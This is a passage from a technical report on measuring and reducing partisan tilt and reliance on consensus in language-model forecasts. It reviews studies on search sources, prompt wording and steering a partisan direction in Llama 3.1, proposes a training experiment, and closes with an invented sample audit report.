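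| GPT-5 Mini | Much weaker |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Much weaker |

Search therefore seems to have produced much of the lean in two models but can't explain it in the other two. Grok's citations also suggest a cause besides search. When Grok searched only the web, national newspapers were the main source in 48% of its answers, yet it had one of the strongest leans toward the Communists. The party's open website is also easy to collect as training data, so its material may have influenced these models before they searched for it.

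A better test leaves search on and changes only the sources, so the model can still look up information. Miyazaki and Hall did this by giving Grok access to posts on X as well as the web. The change had a small but real effect on Grok's recommendations. Those for the governing Liberal Democrats fell by 1.4 percentage points and those for the Communists by 1.0, while those for Reiwa, another left-wing party, rose by 1.9.

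A model's party recommendations don't show how it forecasts elections, since it could recommend the Communists to a voter and still forecast few seats for them. Similarly, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* found that searching state media changes models' answers, but did not show that it makes their forecasts worse. The experiment by Khandoga and colleagues on Ukrainian cities is still the best evidence that documents can push forecasts in a wrong direction, although the error there does not favor Democrats or Republicans.

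### Rewording the prompt

In the Japanese study, the wording of the prompt mattered more than the sources. Miyazaki and Hall found that a voter's stated views changed the voting recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while details such as gender changed them by at most 7 points. A voter's views should affect voting advice but not a forecast of who will win, so an effect of that size in a forecast would show deference to the user.

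Lerner and Yvon cite research in which models' political answers changed when the question offered "disagree or agree" instead of "agree or disagree". A tilt measured with a single wording could therefore be caused by that wording. Ceron and colleagues addressed this by asking about each policy statement in 72 ways and collecting 30 answers to each version. If an auditor does the same with forecasts and the tilt appears in nearly every version, the wording is not its cause.

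### A partisan direction inside Llama 3.1

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for partisanship inside a model instead of in its answers. Llama 3.1 8B processes text in 32 stages, called layers, and each layer represents the text so far as a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the post-trained version and recorded these numbers at the end of each tweet. At every layer, Tam then trained a probe, a simple statistical model that estimates the author's party from the numbers:

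P(Republican) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c)).

Here h is the list of 4,096 numbers, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, and c is a constant. The weights define a direction, and the further h lies along it, the more strongly the probe classifies the tweet as Republican.

At layer 18, the probe had an AUC of 0.945, meaning that a random Republican tweet has a 94.5% chance of scoring higher than a random Democratic one. Guessing would give 50%. On tweets held back from the probe's training, the AUC was 0.935. When Tam asked the model directly which party each author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. Many tweets have no political content, which lowers its accuracy, but the model also seems to represent more about party than its answers show.

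Tam then changed the numbers at layer 18 while the model was completing 150 political sentences. With u as the direction w scaled to a length of 1, removing the direction means replacing h with

h − (h·u)u.

Pushing the model left or right means subtracting or adding a multiple of u, in this case 15–30% of the length of h.

For the prompt "Medicare for All would", a push to the left produced praise for fairer healthcare, while a push to the right produced the phrase "nightmare for taxpayers" and an invented quotation from a Republican congressman. The pushes also changed answers to some questions that name no party. When asked where to move in the United States, the model suggested cities such as Portland and Seattle after a push to the left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha after a push to the right. Its advice on buying a car did not change in any partisan way.

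Some results did not follow the expected pattern. The model still generated an argument against repealing Obamacare after a push to the right, and text describing the addition of Supreme Court seats as a "grave threat" after a push to the left. Removing the direction did not reliably make the text neutral either, because the sentence about Medicare for All ended with a conservative argument. Tam suggests that one direction may not capture all of the model's partisanship.

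The experiment shows that the model represents party and that changing this representation changes the text it generates, but not that its forecasts are biased. An unbiased forecaster also needs to represent party, because a candidate's party helps predict who will win. Tam could steer the model toward either party, so the existence of the direction does not show whether the model favors one without steering. Some completions could be read as predictions, such as the claim that a $15 minimum wage would cost the average family $1,200 a year, but Tam did not collect probabilities or check outcomes.

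*Reading or Remembering?* makes a similar distinction for leakage. A probe can show that a model could use information about the future, but only a comparison of forecasts can show that it does. To test for partisanship the same way, an auditor could have the model forecast the same resolved questions with the partisan direction intact, with it removed, and with a random direction removed instead. If the tilt shrank only when the partisan direction was removed, that direction would be part of the cause. The auditor would also have to check accuracy, because removing information about party could make election forecasts worse.

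Even that result would not show that the tilt came from the training text, because Tam studied only the post-trained model. Running the same test on the model before post-training would help separate the effects of the training text from those of post-training.

### The missing experiment

Researchers have tested how changing the political slant of training text affects a model's opinions, and how changing the dates of the text affects its forecasts. No published study seems to have tested how changing the political slant affects forecasts.

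The researcher makes three copies of one model and trains them further, one on left-leaning news, one on right-leaning news, and one on an equal mix, all up to the same date. OLMo is a good choice because its training data are public. The three news collections should be the same size and cover the same events. Otherwise the copies could differ because one side's outlets reported a scandal that the other side's ignored. A second version of the experiment could let the coverage differ to show how much that matters.

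All copies should have the same post-training and receive the same prompts, without access to search. The researcher should repeat the training several times for each collection, because two copies trained on identical text can differ by chance. The researcher should also give each copy an opinion questionnaire. If the left-news and right-news copies still give the same answers, the training was too weak to test whether the text biases forecasts.

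The copies then forecast events from after the date. With s coded as in the tilt regression, and equal numbers of questions favouring each party, the effect of the news is

T = average of s × (left-news forecast − right-news forecast).

If the left-news copy gives a Democrat a 58% chance and the right-news copy gives 52%, that question contributes +0.06. The outcome cancels out, as in any comparison of two models. If the gap between the two forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.1, detecting a T of 0.03 takes about 90 independent questions, as in the test against market prices.

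Outcomes are still necessary to find out which copies are wrong. The tilts in this table are invented.

| Left-news copy | Mixed-news copy | Right-news copy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | Each side's news causes a tilt toward that side |
| +0.06 | +0.03 | 0 | News causes a difference, and the left-leaning news seems to mislead more |
| +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.04 | The added news has no effect, and any tilt comes from earlier training or from luck |

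An unexpected national swing would shift all three figures in each row together, so the differences within a row are more reliable than the figures themselves.

The result would support inheritance if T is clearly above zero in repeated training runs and follows the pattern of partisan bias in people. T should be largest on the questions that most divide the parties, and the gap in economic forecasts should reverse when the presidency changes parties. To check the reversal, the researcher would run the experiment with one date under a Democratic president and another under a Republican. If the left-news copy forecast a worse economy than the right-news copy both times, the reason might be that left-leaning outlets write more about economic hardship. Comparing the left-news copy's errors with those of Democrats in the Michigan survey would then show whether the model's bias resembles the human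 one.

The result would count against inheritance if the copies disagreed about policy but T stayed very close to zero. A 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.05 would be inconclusive. Narrowing it to about ±0.01 would take around 400 independent questions.

A positive result would show that partisan news can tilt forecasts, but not that it has tilted the models people use now. Training a fourth copy on left-leaning and right-leaning news in the 1.77 to 1 ratio that Ceron and colleagues found in OLMo 3's main pretraining data could help. If the two kinds of news have equal and opposite effects of 0.05, as in the first row of the table, and the effects add up, this copy's tilt would be about +0.014. Detecting a tilt that small would take around 6,400 independent questions if the forecasts are compared with outcomes, but only about 400 if they are compared with those of the evenly mixed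 copy.

A negative result would also have limits, because pretraining uses far more text than any later round of training on news, and Feng and colleagues found that further training usually moved opinions only a little. Ruling out an effect of pretraining would require training models from scratch on politically different text, as talkie's developers did with text from different periods.

The same design could test for consensus bias. One copy would train on ordinary news and another on the same articles without the polls, market prices and expert predictions. The predictions in the text would be the likely cause of the bias if the first copy's forecasts were closer to the prevailing view and less accurate than the second's, both on subjects where that view is too high and on subjects where it is too low.

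## Reducing partisan tilt and reliance on consensus

Some remedies can work whatever caused the bias, because they adjust forecasts the model has already made. Others change the model's training, the documents it reads or the question it receives. Researchers have tested many of these remedies for their effect on accuracy or even-handed wording, but hardly ever for their effect on partisan tilt in forecasts.

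### Subtracting a measured tilt

An auditor who has measured a model's tilt can subtract it from each new forecast. Subtracting a fixed number of percentage points can give impossible results, such as turning 2% into −2%. The subtraction therefore uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value:

corrected log-odds = original log-odds − t × s.

Here t is the size of the correction, and s is +1, −1 or 0, as in the tilt regression. Near 50%, a change of 0.16 in log-odds moves a probability by about 4 percentage points, so a tilt of 0.04 gives a t of about 0.16. If a "yes" favours the Democrats, a forecast of 0.62 becomes 0.58, and one of 0.95 becomes 0.94. If a "yes" favours the Republicans, 0.62 becomes 0.66. When many forecasts are far from 50%, correcting the same average tilt takes a larger t, so it is safer to estimate t directly from the log-odds.

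Subtracting the whole estimate is usually a mistake, because part of it is chance. If the true tilt is b, its estimate has a standard error of e, and the auditor removes a fraction k of the estimate, the expected squared tilt that remains is

(1 − k)² × b² + k² × e².

The expected squared tilt that remains is smallest when k = b² / (b² + e²), where k is the share of the estimated tilt removed, b is the true tilt and e is the standard error of the estimate. For a tilt of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.03, k is 0.0016/0.0025, or 64%. Removing nothing leaves an expected squared tilt of 0.0016, removing the full estimate leaves 0.0009, and removing 64% leaves about 0.0006. The auditor knows only the estimated tilt, which chance tends to make too large. A more cautious rule subtracts e² from the squared estimate before using it as b², which reduces k to 44% for an estimate of 0.04.

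In the IARPA contest described earlier, one successful entrant subtracted people's estimated political biases from their forecasts. Nobody seems to have published a test of this correction on a language model. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested a similar method, which made a separate adjustment for each source of questions, such as Polymarket or a database of economic statistics, and used a penalty to keep the adjustments small. In preliminary tests, the method raised Kimi K2.5's score by 1 to 2 points on the Brier Index but did not clearly improve Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so a correction needs to be retested whenever the model changes.

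A correction may not carry over to new candidates either. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* recommends correcting models' estimates with past polls and checking each candidate separately. If a model overrated Kamala Harris because it had little information about her, a correction fitted to that error would make its forecasts for the next Democratic candidate too low.

The calculation takes little computation, but people have to code the political direction of every new question. Checking the correction takes many questions. If the true tilt is 0.04 and the errors have a spread of 0.4, removing 64% of the tilt improves the Brier score by only about 0.0014. Confirming that gain would take about 1,700 independent questions that the auditor had not used to estimate the tilt.

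### Balancing the documents a model reads

If the tilt comes from search, a designer could require the system to read equal numbers of articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, or run one copy of the system on each set and average the forecasts. The experiment by Khandoga and colleagues supports the general idea, since adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the models' lean toward predicting Russian captures, but it did not test American partisan news.

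Equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles do not guarantee an accurate forecast. Suppose left-leaning coverage supports a 70% chance of some event and right-leaning coverage supports 40%. A forecaster who weighs both equally might settle on 55%, which is 15 points too low if the left-leaning coverage is right. It may be better to require polls, official figures and news agency reports first, and to balance only the commentary.

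A strict rule about sources could also make a model miss important news. Alur and colleagues ran their system on 64 prediction markets that closed within days. Its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is worse than answering 50% every time. A rule that removed even a small part of that benefit would reduce accuracy more than a typical tilt does.

To check the remedy, the auditor runs the model on the same new questions with ordinary search and with balanced search. As in the test against market prices, about 90 independent questions may be enough to detect a shift of 0.03. The auditor must then compare both sets of forecasts with outcomes to see whether the shift improved them.

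### Mirrored wordings and hidden party names

Averaging a model's answers to mirrored questions removes yes bias but not partisan tilt, and it requires asking both versions of every question. The averaged answers always add up to 100%, so a total of 100% is not evidence that averaging worked. An auditor has to check whether the average signed error is closer to zero on new questions.

The auditor can go further and replace names and party labels with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", so the model cannot react to the party itself. But party is useful information. Suppose Republicans win 80% of the races in a certain group of states. A model given the labels can forecast 80% for each Republican and 20% for each Democrat, with an expected Brier score of 0.16. Without the labels or anything else to separate the candidates, its best forecast is 50%, which scores 0.25. That increase of 0.09 is more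 than 50 times the 0.0016 that a four-point tilt would add.

Anonymizing the candidates also prevents the model from searching for news about the race, and the model may still recognise them from their biographies. Hiding the parties is therefore more useful as a test than for producing forecasts.

### Why equal forecasts can be unfair

Training can make a model treat the two sides more evenly in its writing. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave models matching requests about opposing subjects, such as gun control and gun rights. Another language model judged whether the answers were similar in tone and whether each was helpful. Both scores are needed to detect bias, because a model can keep an even tone by hedging on everything, or be helpful by enthusiastically endorsing whatever the prompt suggests.

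Phan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, with about 500 prompts for each goal. On the prompts about tone, balanced answers received the highest reward, but unhelpful answers received none, however balanced they were. The model's score for even tone rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both final scores were higher than those of every leading model in the comparison.

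The method would be harmful if a developer adapted it to reward equal probabilities for both parties. Suppose the Democrat has a 70% chance in one Senate race and the Republican has a 50% chance in another. A model trained this way might give each candidate 60%. Each forecast would be ten points off, which adds 0.01 to its expected Brier score. The forecasts would understate the Democrat's chance and overstate the Republican's, creating a ten-point tilt toward Republicans.

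A fair forecaster makes errors that favour neither party on average, which often requires giving the parties very different chances. In the 2026 House election, for example, giving each party 50% would have scored far worse than Polymarket's 94.5% for the Democrats.

### Training on what happened

A developer can instead train a model on resolved questions. The model forecasts an event, the developer scores the forecast against the outcome, and training makes better-scoring answers more likely. The Brier score suits this purpose because it rewards honest estimates.

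In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) used a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained this way. On 113 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament, it scored about as well as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. Their employer, Mantic, reports that the training raised the model's score on that tournament's questions from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

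These results are about accuracy, and training for accuracy might barely reduce a partisan tilt. A four-point tilt worsens a model's accuracy score so little that the randomness of individual outcomes would largely hide it. Training could even create a tilt if most of the political questions came from one election, because chance alone can make forecasts for a single election look heavily tilted. A model trained only on the 2026 results might learn that Democrats usually do better than expected.

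The training questions should therefore depend on many separate events, and the auditor should test the model on a later election. The questions also need outcomes that the model has not already learned, or the training will reward memory. This requires access to the model's weights, so most users of commercial chatbots cannot do it themselves.

Developers should be careful about using crowd forecasts as a substitute for outcomes. Metaculus tuned a prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring the model's forecasts closer to those of the site's users. The tuned prompt did this, but it averaged 2.76 points per question in a live tournament, compared with 4.71 for the original prompt. Some of that gap may be luck, but training a model to agree with the crowd is an obvious way to give it a consensus bias.

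### Methods that help people

Psychologists have long tried to reduce bias in people's judgments, often by having them consider the opposite, which means looking for reasons their first answer might be wrong. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) gave people a 45-minute training course that warned them about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The course also taught them to start from how often similar events happen, average estimates from several sources and avoid overconfidence.

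They randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training, and to work alone, alone while seeing other people's forecasts, or in teams. The table gives average first-year Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question. The original scores use a scale from 0 to 2, so they are halved here.

| | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.200 | 0.180 |
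| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.195 | 0.170 |
| In a team | 0.165 | 0.150 |

Both training and teamwork helped. But the training combined several lessons, so we can't tell how much the warning about confirmation bias contributed. The study also did not measure partisan bias. Seeing other people's forecasts made individuals more accurate, but it might also have made their errors more alike.

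The study did not test paying for accuracy, because volunteers received $150 for the first year however well they did, though leaderboards gave them a reason to care about their scores. The surveys described earlier provide better evidence on payment, which sometimes shrank partisan gaps a lot and sometimes hardly at all. Keeping score over a long period might do more. *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), whose abstract appears on Marginal Revolution, argues that tournaments should, in theory, bring opposing views closer together by rewarding people who change their minds when the facts change.

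The evidence that similar instructions help language models is less clear. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapted five psychological methods for reducing prejudice. It applied them by putting worked examples in the prompt, training models on such examples, or guiding models through revising their own answers. Guided revision, alone or combined with training, worked best across three models. But *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that no prompt-based method worked consistently across the models it tested. Both papers concern social stereotypes, which a model can often avoid by drawing no conclusions from someone's group, but an election forecaster has to consider what a candidate's party implies.

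Murphy's forecasting system offers closer evidence on the effect of considering the opposite. After every search, the model updates notes containing its current probability, the main evidence on each side and the questions it still needs to answer. On market questions, keeping these notes raised the Brier Index by 5.3 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.1 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 scored 0.6 points lower with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The notes may have helped by improving the searches, so these gains do not isolate that effect.

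Metaculus has found some support for another lesson from the human training, which is to calculate how often similar events happen. In a survey of people who built bots for its autumn 2025 tournament, 40% of the top 15 said they did this, compared with 7% of the lower-scoring half of the prize winners. The calculation may not explain the top builders' success, because better designers may do more of everything. Prompts that emphasised Bayesian updating, the formal method of revising probabilities, did worse than others in two small experiments.

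Asking a model for opposing arguments takes little effort. The auditor should test the prompt on both political and neutral questions, because the extra arguments may just make the model more cautious about everything.

### Forecasting before seeing the price

The simplest way to prevent a model from copying a market price is to hide the price until the model has given its own forecast. A formula then combines the two. With the weights that Alur and colleagues found for heavily traded markets, about two thirds on the price and one third on the system, a price of 0.70 and a model forecast of 0.55 give

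2/3 × 0.70 + 1/3 × 0.55 = 0.65.

The weights do not have to be exact. The 95% confidence interval for the price's weight ran from 0.53 to 0.80, and weights in that range would put the combined forecast between 0.63 and 0.67.

Murphy put the price in the prompt instead, which greatly improved the system's scores on market questions. A model can therefore make good use of a price it sees, but it may not be good at judging how far to trust that price. Murphy also let the model look up the market's recent price history to help it judge this, but the history did not seem to help. On 200 market questions, the finished system scored 2.3 points higher on the Brier Index than the price alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

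Combining the forecasts separately lets the auditor see the weight on the price and change it for different subjects. The designer needs resolved questions to fit the weights, and has to block market sites and news stories that quote market prices. Running the slope test described earlier on new questions shows whether the price still has too much weight.

An auditor who has measured the tilt of the model's own forecasts should correct them before combining them with the price. If the model's forecast has a weight of one third, a tilt of 0.04 adds only about 0.013 to the combined forecast, so subtracting the full 0.04 afterwards would remove too much.

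### Averaging different systems

Another way to depend less on one prevailing view is to average several forecasters that make different mistakes. For any question, the squared error of the average is

average squared error of the forecasters − average squared distance of their forecasts from the average.

Suppose two models forecast 0.5 and 0.7 for an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.09, which average 0.17. Averaging the forecasts gives 0.6, which has a squared error of 0.16. This is lower by 0.01, the square of each forecast's 0.1 distance from 0.6. If both models had forecast 0.6, averaging would not have reduced the error.

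Repeated forecasts from one system differ slightly, so averaging them improves accuracy a little. In a test by Alur and colleagues, a single forecast had a Brier score of 0.118 and the average of ten scored 0.114. Most of the improvement came from the first five.

Combining forecasts from different models can improve accuracy further. Aitchison and colleagues tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model. The best combination used two forecasts from their specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok lowered the score by 1.7 points on the 100-point scale, although Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own. Leaving out either Gemini or GPT-5 lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other.

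They used the same 113 questions to choose the best combination and to measure its score, so its advantage is probably exaggerated. The researchers also collected the background material in advance and gave it to the models in fixed prompts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the benefit of letting each model find its own sources, which might do more to keep them from all repeating the same commentary.

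Choosing the most unusual models is not a reliable way to build a better crowd, because a model can be unusual by often being wrong. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) grouped models by how they reasoned and found that a crowd of representatives from the different groups performed better than a crowd of the models that differed most from one another. Two small tests by Metaculus suggest that having one model play several characters does not help either.

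Designers who fit a weight for each model should use only questions that resolved after all the models' training ended. Douven found that large commercial models appeared 35.8% better than small ones on the full set of questions but only 8.9% better on those later questions. Weights fitted to the full set would be too high for models that had learned the answers in training.

Averaging can also dilute the one forecast that got something right. Murphy's system forecast five times whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. One forecast took into account that the site used fixed map images, which someone would have to edit by hand, and put the chance at 28%. The average was 57%, and the name did not appear.

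Alur and colleagues try to prevent this by having a supervising model run new searches to investigate disagreements between forecasts. In their tests, this improved the score from 0.1140 for a simple average to 0.1125. A supervisor that only read the forecasts did worse than the average, partly because it gave too much weight to outliers. Murphy found that a similar supervisor with search also did worse than a simple average.

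Discussion between models has mixed results too. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that discussion improved group judgments more than averaging did, as long as the models came from different companies. The study used three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the experiment by Fortuna and Bertalanič, debate made models agree without correcting their shared errors. Averaging more models would not reduce a tilt that they all share.

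### Pushing averages away from 50%

An average can be too cautious when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose an event starts with even odds, and two forecasters each find a separate piece of evidence that makes it three times as likely to happen as not. Each says 75%. Someone with both pieces would multiply the odds (3 × 3 = 9 to 1) and say 90%, but the average of their forecasts is 75%.

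The usual correction multiplies the log-odds of the average by a number greater than 1. Alur and colleagues use √3, or about 1.73, which turns 75% into 87%.

| Evidence | Best forecast | Average | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster has different evidence | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both have the same evidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

In the second row, the correction makes a good forecast overconfident. Language models are at particular risk of this because they often rely on the same training text and news.

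In Alur and colleagues' test, the correction improved the Brier score of the averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. When they chose the multiplier from a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, so a little over half of the gain remained. Murphy found no clear gain from a similar correction with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correction always worsens a forecast that is on the wrong side of 50%. For example, it lowers a 40% forecast to 33% for an event that happens.

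Pushing the average forecast away from 50% can also enlarge a partisan tilt. If the right forecast is 50% and a model's forecast is 54%, multiplying the log-odds by √3 gives 57%, so the tilt grows from four points to seven. The designer should therefore subtract the tilt before adjusting the average, then test the whole procedure on new questions.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Averaging cannot help when most of the crowd is wrong in the same way. The "surprisingly popular" method is meant to find these cases. People give their own answer and estimate the share of others who will agree, and the method selects the answer that is more common than people predicted.

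Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, explain it with the question of whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. Most people wrongly say east. Suppose 30% know that it is west and expect only 15% of others to agree, while the other 70% expect 90% to agree with them. The average prediction for "west" is

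0.30 × 15% + 0.70 × 10% = 11.5%.

The actual share is 30%, so "west" is surprisingly popular, and the method chooses it.

Forecasting is harder because nobody knows the answer yet. Five days before the 2018 midterms, Rutchick and colleagues asked 309 Americans to predict a selection of 110 races. The table shows how many races each method called correctly, counting a tie as half.

| Forecasters | Majority choice | Surprisingly popular choice |
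|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 87 | 88 |
| People who called themselves extremely knowledgeable | 85 | 79 |
| People who did well on a political quiz | 87.5 | 91 |

FiveThirtyEight's polling model called 95 races. The surprisingly popular method gained one race among all participants and 3.5 among those who did well on the quiz, but it lost six among those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, an earlier study of American football, is hard to interpret because its abstract reports that the method beat every alternative, while Rutchick and colleagues report that it lost to the majority choice in that study.

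Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, argue that the method is poorly suited to language models. They prove that, under their assumptions, majority voting should separate right answers from wrong ones at least as well. They attribute this to capable models making fewer of the systematic errors that the method exploits in people. Their proposed alternative, which also uses the relationships between models' answers, did better than majority voting on several tests.

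The main proof assumes that models make independent mistakes, though the results also extend to cases where they don't. The tests used questions with a fixed set of answers, so the original method might still help with forecasts on which many models share an error. On political questions, people exaggerate how much the parties' expectations differ, and an error about what others think could make the wrong answer look surprisingly popular. The method also chooses an answer without giving it a probability, so a forecaster would need a further step to produce one. It is worth adopting only if it beats a simple average on new questions.

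### A sample audit report

The report below is for an invented model. Its 310 questions come in groups of five that depend on the same event, so they provide about as much information as 155 independent questions.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| System | Model Q, version 3, with search but no access to market prices |
| Questions | 310 on US politics from 62 separate events, half favouring each party, plus 200 neutral questions |
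| Selection and coding | Written selection rule; coders from both parties agreed on each question's direction before seeing any forecasts |
| Leakage | None possible, because the model forecast every event before it happened |
| Brier score | 0.14 for the model, 0.12 for the market price |
| Yes bias | +0.03 on political questions and +0.03 on neutral ones |
| Partisan tilt | +0.04, toward the Democrats (standard error 0.03; 95% interval −0.02 to +0.10) |
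| Tilt by subject | Economy +0.06, elections +0.02 |
| Deference to the user's party | 0.01 in either direction |
| Best weight on the market price | 0.67 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.88) |
| Weight the model gives the price when it sees it | 0.90 |
| Corrections | Average mirrored wordings; remove 64% of the estimated tilt; hide the price, then combine it with the forecast at a weight of two thirds |
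| Tilt on 310 new questions | +0.02 after correction (standard error 0.03) |
| Brier score on the new questions | 0.117 when the model sees the price, 0.113 with the separate combination |
| Finding | The model gives the market price too much weight. The audit does not establish a partisan tilt, but cannot rule out one of several points toward the Democrats. |
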